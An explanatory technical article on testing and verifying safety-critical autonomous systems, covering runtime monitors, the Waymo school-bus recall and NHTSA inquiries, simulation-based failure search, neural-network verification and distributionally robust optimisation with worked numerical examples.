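| Rule | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
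|---|---|---|
| The taxi never passes a bus whose arm is out | Yes, with one violation | No |
| The taxi eventually reaches the depot | No, it may still get there | Yes, on arrival |
| The taxi stays still until the arm folds in | Yes | Yes |
| Whenever the taxi stops, it eventually sets off again | No | No |
| Whenever the taxi stops, it sets off again within ten minutes | Yes | No |

A monitor can never tell whether the fourth rule holds or has been broken, because a taxi that has stood still for a week may still move, and one that has always moved on so far may get stuck tomorrow. Adding a deadline, as in the fifth rule, lets the monitor detect a violation.

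An invariant is like the rule in the first row because it contains the word "always". A monitor can refute it immediately but can never confirm it, so even after ten million bus stops without a violation, the verdict is still "not yet known". To predict whether the invariant will hold in future, an assessor needs the statistical reasoning used for failure-free miles, which assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same.

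Unlike a proof, the monitor checks the real program on the real road, so it can catch a violation whatever the cause. But it covers only the journeys that took place, rather than every possible journey of the modelled car, as a proof does.

Like a safety filter, a monitor relies on the taxi's own perception, so it won't register a violation at a bus the taxi failed to detect.

### Checking the assumptions behind the proof

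A monitor for the invariant "the car never touches the wall" reports a violation only on impact, which is too late. A more useful monitor would detect when the proof no longer applies. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed a method for this, ModelPlex, first published in 2014.

ModelPlex starts from a model that engineers have already proved safe, containing both the controller's permitted choices and the physics. At each step the computer compares the last measured state with the present one and tests whether any run of the model could lead from one to the other. Testing this directly would be slow, so a theorem prover does the work beforehand and reduces it to plain arithmetic. The prover justifies each step of the reduction, so the resulting check matches the model exactly. For the car, after a tenth of a second of full braking, the check is

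v_new = v − 0.5 and d_new = d − 0.1 · (v + v_new)/2,

with some tolerance for sensor noise. As long as the check passes, the real car is behaving like a car that the proof covers.

On the wet road, the car starts braking at 20 m/s, 42 metres from the wall. After 0.1 seconds the model predicts a speed of 19.5 m/s, but the car is doing 19.6 m/s, so the check comparing the two fails. The ordinary safe-set test, d ≥ v²/10, still passes then because it uses the wrong braking figure, and it first fails after 0.6 seconds. The monitor for the rule returns "false" after three seconds, when the car hits the wall.

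Even the earliest of these alarms comes too late, because the car needed 50 metres to stop and had 42. Gentler braking beforehand wouldn't have given a warning either. A car can slow at 2 m/s² on a wet road as well as on a dry one, so the check passes without testing the assumption about hard braking. An assumption that is tested only in an emergency needs other evidence, such as a rain sensor reading, a measurement of wheel slip, or a report from another car that has just braked hard on the same street.

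Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a predictive check. Engineers specify how far the world may depart from the model, and the computer accepts a command only if the car stays safe under every departure within that range. If the brakes can deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², the safe set becomes d ≥ v²/8, and at 20 m/s the car must start braking 50 metres from the wall, even on dry days. The check would still not keep the car safe on a road that allows only 3 m/s², but the comparison with the model would at least show that something was wrong.

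ModelPlex also derives a check on the controller, which tests whether the verified controller could have chosen each command. This catches a program that differs from the one the engineers verified. None of these checks can catch a badly chosen rule, because they all take the rule from the model.

### Filter logs and software updates

Where a safety filter enforces the invariant, its log is another source of evidence. Suppose the filter corrects the planner twice in every 1,000 kilometres before an update and 20 times after it. The margin for error has shrunk, even if the taxi has broken no rules and the rule monitor has recorded no violations, because each correction relies on the filter and its assumptions. If the failure rate per correction stays the same, ten times as many corrections would mean ten times as many expected failures.

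It also helps to log how often a constraint binds, meaning that the limit determines the action rather than the planner's preference. A planner that is constantly at a limit depends on exactly where that limit is set. Statistical drift detection can distinguish a real rise in either count from chance. A fall is harder to interpret because the planner may have improved or the filter may have stopped receiving the right data.

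Software updates need a separate check. A new planner leaves a safety filter's proof intact, but an update that changes how the taxi detects buses, predicts other drivers or measures distance may break the assumptions the proof depends on. Engineers can list the components behind each assumption and rerun the relevant tests whenever one of them changes. Current rules give little help with this. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that most conventional methods assume engineers can state the requirements completely before the system goes into operation.

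### Waymo and the school buses

The best-documented field test of these ideas is the school-bus fault in Waymo's robotaxis. Waymo explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The taxis had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A taxi that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the red lights were still flashing. The feature was already in use, but this behaviour appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the taxis predicted what other road users would do.

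Both rules were sensible on their own, but the designers had let one override the other. Staying stopped for a school bus was therefore never an invariant in the strict sense, and the recall report mentions no proof about it. The case shows how people find out that a fleet is breaking a rule it should never break, and how hard it is to establish afterwards that a fix has worked, but it can't show how well a proof holds on the road.

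Waymo's own monitoring found part of the problem. On 22 September, it recorded a taxi that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued past the stop arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. The company's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events.

Also on 22 September, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about this one incident. Waymo's taxis were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that there had been other such incidents.

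The Atlanta case led the Austin Independent School District in Texas to review video from its buses, which carry cameras to catch drivers who ignore the stop arm. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, and staff found the violations only when they reviewed the recordings. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a taxi drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road.

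Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, argues that most reports of robotaxis illegally passing school buses come from Austin because the buses there have automated cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on somebody witnessing the violation. Koopman suggests that school districts consider fitting such cameras when robotaxis arrive. A camera on the bus is a valuable check because it doesn't share the taxi's sensors or software, so it still records the taxi going past if the taxi fails to recognise the bus.

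The district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. However, in a 2026 recall over freeway construction zones, the company did restrict freeway driving until it had found and dealt with the causes (Waymo, 2026).

### Did the fix work?

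Waymo installed new software across its fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025. In the new version, moving out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. After hearing about Austin's letter, NHTSA emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it had developed a fix and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 10 December Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the update, so none had to be brought in for repair. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the company believed its taxis now did better than human drivers around school buses.

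Austin ISD's letter had pointed out that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's assurance of 5 November that updates were in place. The district's 19 videos end on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the roll-out took until the 17th. Some or all of the five taxis may still have been running the old software, so these violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem.

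This excuse doesn't apply to later violations. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes a district official on a 1 December case in which the bus had stood with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before the taxi passed. Waymo also brought two cars to a four-hour test with seven school buses from different manufacturers. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports two or three more violations after the test. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from federal accident investigators, lists two more in Austin, on 12 and 14 January.

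The monitor would return the verdict "false" on the rule that the taxis never pass a stopped school bus after just one of these incidents. The November repair may still have worked. On 12 January the taxi did stop, and drove on only after a remote human assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. This broke the same rule, but the fault was different from the one in the recall report.

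There may have been other causes from the start. Waymo's recall report links 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 14 November. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). Any violations before 20 August can't be due to the release that Waymo blames. Koopman thinks that whether the behaviour was new matters well beyond school buses, because if it was old, Waymo either didn't know or didn't act, and if it was new, the company's earlier miles were a poor guide to the safety of its current software.

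To separate these possibilities, an investigator needs more than a list of violations. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, is a good guide to what else to collect. The agency asked how many times each taxi had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a failure rate and compare it with that of human drivers. It asked which software version each taxi was running during each incident, which separates failures that happened before the fix from failures of the fix itself. It also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident, and for every relevant design change since March 2020.

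On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed this investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles. In the filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the agency states that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not found that the fix failed, but the query could lead to a new or wider recall.

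The word "majority" is hard to interpret because the totals are confidential. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and there have been roughly 35 school weeks since. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 20 incidents in the first period and 21 in the second. Most would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 0.6. The number of incidents also depends on the size of the fleet and the number of cities, which is why NHTSA's question about encounters is important.

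Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports the same claim. If accurate, it is some evidence of improvement, at least in Austin, where cameras record violations. There have been about 20 school weeks since the end of March, and by the 3/n rule, no violations in that time puts a 95% upper bound of 0.15 a week on the violation rate, a tenth of the rate the district measured in autumn 2025. This assumes that Waymo's taxis still meet Austin's buses about as often as before, and that the district still cites every violation it records.

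An absence of citations is much weaker evidence in cities where buses have no cameras. A good record since March would also not answer NHTSA's questions about the November 2025 software, because later changes may have caused the improvement.

How Waymo compares with human drivers is also unsettled. Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo's record on school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, while the company believes its record is better. Human drivers are an undemanding standard here, since five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus on 12 January.

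## How are a system's worst failures searched for before release?

Waymo's school-bus fault was discovered only after the software was driving on public streets. Engineers use worst-case search to look for such faults during development. They usually run it in simulation, where a crash harms nobody and they can control the weather, the sensors and the other drivers.

### Why random simulation wastes effort

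The simplest method is to simulate ordinary traffic and wait for something to go wrong. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, simulated a driverless car on 234 million highway runs of 400 metres each, among cars that behaved like those in recorded traffic. It crashed about 37 times in some 94 million kilometres, or about once in 6.3 million runs, and nearly all the other runs revealed nothing about how the car fails.

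Suppose each run ends in a crash with a small probability p. After n runs, the 90% margin of error on the estimated crash rate, as a fraction of that rate, is roughly 1.645/√(np). For a 30% margin, np has to be about 30, so the developer needs about 30 crashes. At the rate above, this takes 30/(1.58 × 10⁻⁷), or about 190 million runs, and a new version of the software may need as many again.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure or the failure rate

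Which method is better depends on what the engineers want to know. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three aims. In its notation, x is everything the environment does during a run, such as the movements of other cars and the errors in the sensors, and p(x) is how likely that is. The simulator turns x into a history of the run, f(x), which either obeys the safety rule or breaks it.

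- Falsification looks for any x for which f(x) breaks the rule.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the x with the largest p(x) among those that break the rule.
- Failure probability estimation adds up p(x) over every x that breaks the rule.

Suppose a self-driving taxi fails beside a stopped school bus in only three situations: low sun on a dirty lens, which occurs at one stop in a million; a child running out from behind a parked van, at one in five million; and a sofa falling off the truck ahead, at one in a billion. Falsification succeeds if it finds any of these, even the sofa. Most-likely failure analysis should return the low sun, and failure probability estimation should return the total, about 1.2 failures per million stops. Falsification is enough for finding bugs, but a regulator deciding whether to license the taxi needs the total.

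### Falsification: turning a rule into a number

A test that only reports "passed" can't guide a search for failures, because it doesn't distinguish a run that missed hitting the bus by 8 metres from one that missed by 8 centimetres. Falsification tools therefore give each run a score, called its robustness value. The score is positive if the run obeyed the rule being tested and negative if it broke it, and its size shows by how much. The tools usually express the rule in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed and distance.

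Calculating a rule's margin takes only minimums and maximums. The tool takes the lowest margin in the run for "always", the highest for "eventually", and the lower of the two joined values for "and". A rule that uses all three might require a taxi to always stay at least 2 metres from the bus ahead and to slow to 1 m/s or less at some point within five seconds.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
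| Gap to the bus (m) | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Gap minus 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Speed (m/s) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 minus speed | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The lowest value for the gap is 0.4 and the highest value for the speed is 1. The rule joins the two parts with "and", so the robustness of the run is the smaller of the two, 0.4, which means the taxi passed by a narrow margin.

The search then changes the disturbance to lower this number. If it adds a wet patch in the third second, the taxi slows less. The speeds become 4, 3, 2.4, 0.8 and 0, and the gaps become 12, 8, 5, 2.6 and 1.8. The lowest gap margin is now −0.2, so the robustness is −0.2 and the search has found a counterexample.

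The score compares metres with metres per second, and Corso and colleagues warn that the quantity with the larger numbers can dominate, so engineers often rescale them. Because the score uses minimums and maximums, it can also switch abruptly from depending on one moment to depending on another. This makes it harder to use optimisers that follow a smooth slope. Most tools instead treat the simulator as a black box and use trial-and-improve methods.

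A language model can also run the search. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) give the model the rule, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of earlier runs, then ask it for the next input to try. In one problem, a car with an automatic gearbox must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds, and the model chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings. Full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards gives a robustness of +0.42, a near miss, while full throttle throughout gives −0.21, a violation.

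On 14 of 21 rules from a standard competition, the language model needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools. On six, it typically succeeded with its first simulation. A numerical optimiser starts with no information about what a control does, whereas a language model can use a name such as "throttle" to choose what to try first. This is an advantage on machines with well-named controls. However, the comparison counts only simulations, not the computation needed to run the language model.

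### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification may return the sofa. Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure instead, by treating the environment as an opponent that learns by reinforcement learning how to make the system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the opponent

- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure,
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it doesn't, and
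- at every step before the end, the logarithm of the probability of what the environment just did.

The logarithms are negative, and the less likely the event, the more negative its logarithm. Adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the opponent's search favors the most likely route to a failure. For example, a crash that needs one 1-in-1,000 event scores ln(0.001) = −6.9, while one that needs three separate 1-in-20 events scores 3 × ln(0.05) = −9.0. The search favors the first, which is eight times as likely.

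Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an airborne collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The researchers counted a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, as a failure. The agency supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they could not see, so their opponent chose only the seeds for the simulator's random numbers. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so engineers could replay and study every failure.

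The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. These percentages don't measure how often ACAS X fails in service, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then searched for the worst continuation. The other encounters either had no possible near collision or had one that the search missed.

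In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to react. A pilot who had been above the other aircraft when told to climb was then below it, and climbed towards it. With three aircraft, the search found a flaw in how the systems coordinate. The systems exchange messages in pairs to agree which aircraft climbs and which descends, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which confirmed that the search had found a real flaw without any knowledge of the design.

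Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the opponent when one failed and the other did not. Searching from 2,700 starting positions for each case, they found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. ACAS X gives its warnings later, which avoids needless alarms but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The same method can be used to compare a software update with the version it replaces and search for failures that the update introduced.

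### Importance sampling: making failures common, then correcting the count

Neither method gives a failure rate, because both distort the traffic to produce failures. Importance sampling distorts it too, but keeps track of by how much. Instead of drawing runs from the natural probabilities p(x), the simulator draws them from other probabilities q(x) under which failures are common. It then multiplies each failure by the weight p(x)/q(x):

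P(failure) ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the runs that failed.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one run out of 10,000, and the taxi crashes in 2% of those runs and in no others. The true crash rate is 2 in a million, and by the rule of 30 crashes, random simulation would need 15 million runs to estimate it. Now let the simulator produce a sharp cut-in in half of all runs. Each crash then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 runs there will be about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, and the estimate is

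(100 × 0.0002)/10,000 = 0.000002,

which is the right answer. About 3,000 runs would have been enough for a 30% margin.

A longer run's weight is the product of the weights of its individual moves. If simulated drivers make each of two manoeuvres 100 times as often as real drivers do, a crash that needs both counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash.

The estimate is correct on average only if q(x) is above zero wherever a failure can happen. If the altered traffic never includes a child running out from behind a bus, the estimate leaves out those failures, and the result doesn't show that they are missing. The natural probabilities must also be right. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. This is one reason designers also search over whole probability distributions.

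### Dense reinforcement learning

An engineer can choose q by hand when there is only one kind of cut-in, but good values are hard to find in dense traffic, where dozens of cars each make a choice ten times a second. Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to find them. In their test traffic, the surrounding cars drive naturally most of the time, but at selected moments the network makes one of them do something dangerous, with a probability it has learned. Training penalises crashes that have large weights, because a few of them would make the estimate unreliable.

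Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task, in which the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible. Almost every moment of driving is uneventful, and this obscured the few moments the network could learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore kept only the moments when a crash was a realistic possibility within about the next second, and joined them together. This removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned. In one crash it produced, a car cut in and made the driverless car brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second car changed lanes into the driverless car. The method skips the 28 uneventful steps in between, so the network can link the crash to the cut-in that led to it.

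On the two-lane highway, the method reduced the tests needed from 190 million to about 91,000. It needed roughly 290 crashes instead of 30 because the weights vary, but the crashes came far sooner, in about one run in 300. The same trained traffic worked on a second driving program without further training, and was about 1,000 times faster there than random simulation.

The researchers then drove a real car on two test tracks in Michigan and fed its software virtual traffic, so that it could crash into virtual vehicles without hitting real ones. They reached a 30% margin after 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They calculated that testing with natural traffic would have taken more than 20 million runs on either track.

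Feng and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with estimates from simulated natural traffic. This agreement does not show that the simulated traffic resembles traffic on real streets. The experiments varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, so the estimates could not include crashes caused by fog or a dirty camera.

### Generated failures and learned worlds

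More recent work uses generative models to produce failures. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to generate ways a driverless car could fail in any given traffic situation at a four-way intersection. The model produces many different failures, whereas an optimiser tends to return one worst case. It needs no outside dataset and no knowledge of how the car's software works.

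*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) moves the search for failures into the car. A diffusion model generates errors in the car's observations that would lead to a collision. Because this model is slow, faster models learn to imitate it, and the car's planner uses their output in real time to choose a safer action. At a simulated intersection, this planner had significantly fewer failures and delays than a standard controller.

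Other developers use generative models to build the simulator. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. It produces matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, and use a separate control to change the road layout or traffic signals. They can also replay a recorded drive to simulate what would have happened if the taxi had gone ahead instead of yielding. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way. Because Genie 3 learned from a wide range of videos, the simulator can show scenes that no Waymo car has recorded.

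Generating scenes greatly widens the range of tests, but it doesn't show how likely each scene is, such as an encounter with an elephant. Waymo's account gives no failure rates, and without the natural probabilities p(x), nobody can weight the test results to estimate one. A failure in a generated scene might also result from a flaw in the generated images. Waymo describes scenes converted from real footage as the most realistic.

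### Proving that there is no failure to find

All these methods try one run at a time, so none of them can show that a system has no failures. Exhaustive methods can, if the system is small enough. Reachability analysis, for example, follows every possible run at once. Suppose a car brakes from 20 m/s towards a wall 51 metres away, and its brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s². After one second it has travelled between 17.5 and 18 metres, and it stops after between 40 and 50 metres. This shows that the car cannot hit the wall at any braking strength in that range, whereas a thousand simulations would test only a thousand of those strengths.

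For complicated machines, the tools can't calculate these ranges exactly, so they use slightly larger ones. Any proof remains valid, but the extra width can make a safe system look unsafe.

Neural-network verification applies the same idea to the layers of a network. Take two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and a small network that calculates

y = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a).

We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term can be as large as 1, so adding their maximums only proves that y is at most 2. This bound is too loose because it treats the terms separately, although only one can be above zero at a time. We can complete the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at most 0.5, the first term is at most 0.5, so y is at most 1.5. If a is at least 0.5, the second term is at most 0.5, so y is also at most 1.5. These cases cover every input. Real tools use tighter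 bounds but split problems in the same way, and the number of cases can double with every split.

An annual competition compares the tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The entrants had voted on which problems to include, so this result does not show how often the tools would succeed in industry. The second-placed tool, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108 problems.

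The problems ranged widely in size:

| Network | Parameters | What a proof has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a bounded space of two to six variables |
| Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One image, with each colour value changed by at most 1/255 |
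| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | One image, with changes to between one and all of its 150,528 values |

Parameter count alone is therefore a misleading guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition can include a network with 138 million parameters because each problem concerns small changes to a single picture. The safety certificate problems, which are closest to the invariants discussed earlier, require the tool to prove that a set of states is forward invariant, and they have at most six variables. Even image problems can be slow. In a separate trial with networks trained to be easier to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each, and the figure rose to 14% for the hardest network.

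Language models are even harder to check. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a test of whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, predicts the same next word when the numbers representing its input change very slightly. At one size of change, 40% of the samples passed with the larger of two safety factors. The researchers chose that factor because it removed the wrong results they saw in testing, so a pass is good evidence but not proof.

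A useful proof about a taxi's camera network would have to cover every image of a stopped school bus, and nobody can specify that set. One family of problems in the competition avoids this by attaching an image generator to the network. The generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, and the tool checks whether the network estimates that distance correctly over a range of distances and surroundings. The combined network has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The proof covers only the images the generator can draw.

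The tools also produce incorrect results. Ladner and colleagues recorded one for the winner, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for the last, many of them because of a late bug. The researchers hope eventually to require every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Do searches only find absurd scenarios?

An opponent that controls the traffic can nearly always cause a crash. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. When Feng and colleagues rewarded their network only for crashes, three cars worked together to box in the driverless car. Engineers who receive hundreds of such results may reasonably ignore them.

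The usual remedy is to include likelihood in the score. Corso and colleagues describe one version that subtracts λp(x) from the robustness, where λ is a number the engineer chooses, and searches for the lowest total. The choice of λ can change which failure the search selects. Suppose a one-in-a-billion scenario has a robustness of −2 and a one-in-10,000 scenario has −0.1. If λ is 1,000, the totals are about −2 and −0.2, so the search still selects the one-in-a-billion scenario. If λ is 100,000, they are about −2 and −10.1, so it selects the one-in-10,000 scenario. Adaptive stress testing instead ranks failures by likelihood alone once the search has found them. Stanford AI Lab notes that the subtraction may be easier to optimise in practice.

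Lee and colleagues' search favoured likely failures, but they judged all the failures that affected only ACAS X to be very rare in real flying. This is expected, because even the most likely failure of a very safe system is improbable. In some of the other runs, the pilot flew against the instruction before obeying it, or dived suddenly towards another aircraft. The developers could prevent more of these near collisions by warning pilots earlier, but the system would then give more needless alarms. The conflicting messages between three aircraft were also very rare, but they were a design flaw that the developers could fix.

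The search's result also depends on how good the probabilities are. The simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues think sudden dives are even rarer than their model predicted. For another failure, they could not tell whether the aircraft would ever reach the encounter's starting positions.

Importance sampling handles absurd scenarios better, since a one-in-a-billion crash adds almost nothing to the total if the probabilities are roughly right. Engineers can also exclude implausible behaviour altogether. Corso and colleagues cite work that penalises simulated drivers for breaking traffic laws. This removes the swerving car, but if the penalty is too strict, the search will never test what the taxi does when somebody runs a red light.

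## How can the search cover changed conditions, and not only single scenarios?

A crash rate estimated in simulation depends on the probabilities the simulator assigns to different conditions. These probabilities change with the season and the city, and engineers rarely know them exactly. Distributionally robust optimisation allows for this by judging each design on its average result under the least favourable probabilities that the engineers consider plausible.

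Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They describe it as a blend of stochastic programming and robust optimisation. Stochastic programming minimises the average cost under a single distribution, which the designer has to get right. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and minimises the cost of the worst outcome in a given range. This can make it too cautious, because a rare event counts as much as a common one.

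Dai and colleagues write the combined problem as a game:

min over θ, max over P in 𝒫, of E_P[C(θ, x)].

The designer picks a policy θ. An adversary then picks, from the ambiguity set 𝒫, the distribution P that maximizes the policy's average cost. C(θ, x) is the cost of the policy in scenario x, and E_P is the average when scenarios occur with the probabilities in P. If the true distribution is in 𝒫, the policy's average cost cannot exceed this worst-case average. The guarantee covers only the average, so a single scenario can still have a far higher cost.

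### What protection costs

Suppose a shop orders stock every morning. Demand is 100 units on ordinary days and 200 on busy ones. Each unit left over costs 1, and each unit short costs 4. The owner estimates from the records that 10% of days are busy, but thinks the true figure could be as high as 30%.

If the shop orders 100 units, it has nothing left over on ordinary days and runs 100 short on busy ones, at a cost of 400. The average cost is 40 a day if 10% of days are busy, and 120 if 30% are. If it orders 180, it has 80 left over on ordinary days and runs 20 short on busy ones, and the cost is 80 either way.

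| Order | Average cost, 10% busy days | Average cost, 30% busy days | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 120 | 120 |
| 140 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 180 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 200 | 90 | 70 | 90 |

The robust choice is 180. If the records are right, this protection doubles the shop's costs, from 40 to 80 a day. It pays for itself only if more than 20% of days are busy.

An order of 180 is not the best choice if 10% of days are busy, or if 30% are. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) gives the standard rule for a known distribution. Here, the rule is to order just enough to meet demand in full on at least 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of days, which is 100 units if 10% of days are busy and 200 if 30% are. The robust order of 180 is a hedge between the two, and it depends on the limit the owner sets. If at most 15% of days could be busy, the best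 order would be 100, with a worst case of 60, and the shop would add nothing to its order as protection.

### Three kinds of ambiguity set

In the owner's set, only one number could change. Real problems have many uncertain quantities, so designers usually define the set in one of three ways.

A moment set contains every distribution with a given mean and spread. The shop's records have a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 30. Kuhn and colleagues warn that very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets always include implausible ones. For example, daily sales of 109.7 units on almost every day and 3,110 on one day in 10,000 would have the same mean and standard deviation.

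A divergence set limits how far the adversary can change the probabilities of known outcomes. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q·ln(q/p) over all outcomes, where p is the original probability and q the new one. Raising the share of busy days from 10% to 30% gives a divergence of 0.3·ln(3) + 0.7·ln(7/9) ≈ 0.154. With this measure, the adversary can make busy days more common but cannot introduce a demand of 250 if the original distribution assigns it zero probability.

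A Wasserstein set limits the combination of how much probability the adversary moves and how far it moves it. Turning 20% of days from ordinary to busy moves 0.2 of the probability by 100 units of demand, for a total of 0.2 × 100 = 20. For the same total, the adversary could keep the number of busy days the same and raise demand on those days from 200 to 400.

The choice of set can change the decision completely, even for this small shop:

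| Ambiguity set | Worst case if the shop orders 100 | Worst case if it orders 180 | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence up to 0.154 | 120 | 80 | 180 (worst case 80) |
| Mean 110, standard deviation 30 | 94 | 85 | 132.5 (worst case 60) |
| Wasserstein distance up to 20 | 120 | 160 | 100 (worst case 120) |

The Wasserstein set leads to the smallest order, even though it protects against higher demand, because demand in this set has no upper limit. However much the shop orders, the adversary can push demand beyond that amount and add up to 80 to the average cost, so ordering more doesn't help. If the owner knows that demand always lies between 100 and 200, the best order under the same Wasserstein limit is 180 again.

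### A factory and a distribution centre

Dai and colleagues apply the idea to a factory that supplies a distribution centre. Write F for the factory's stock, S for the centre's stock and B for its backlog of unfilled orders. Each day the factory produces x units and ships y, while a units arrive at the centre and customers order D:

F(tomorrow) = F + x − y

S(tomorrow) − B(tomorrow) = S − B + a − D.

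The invariants are that production never exceeds the factory's capacity that day and shipments never exceed the goods on hand. A generative model trained to respect such limits produces whole sequences of demand, delivery times and capacity, which together form the expected distribution. The policy decides each day's production and shipments from what has happened so far. The adversary picks a distribution from a set around the expected one to maximise the total cost of production, storage and backlog.

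For example, a centre might hold 120 units, receive 60 a day and sell 60 a day. If demand rises to 90 a day, the centre still has 30 units after three days. If instead deliveries start to take three days longer, nothing arrives for three days and a backlog of 60 units builds up. If both happen together, the backlog reaches 150.

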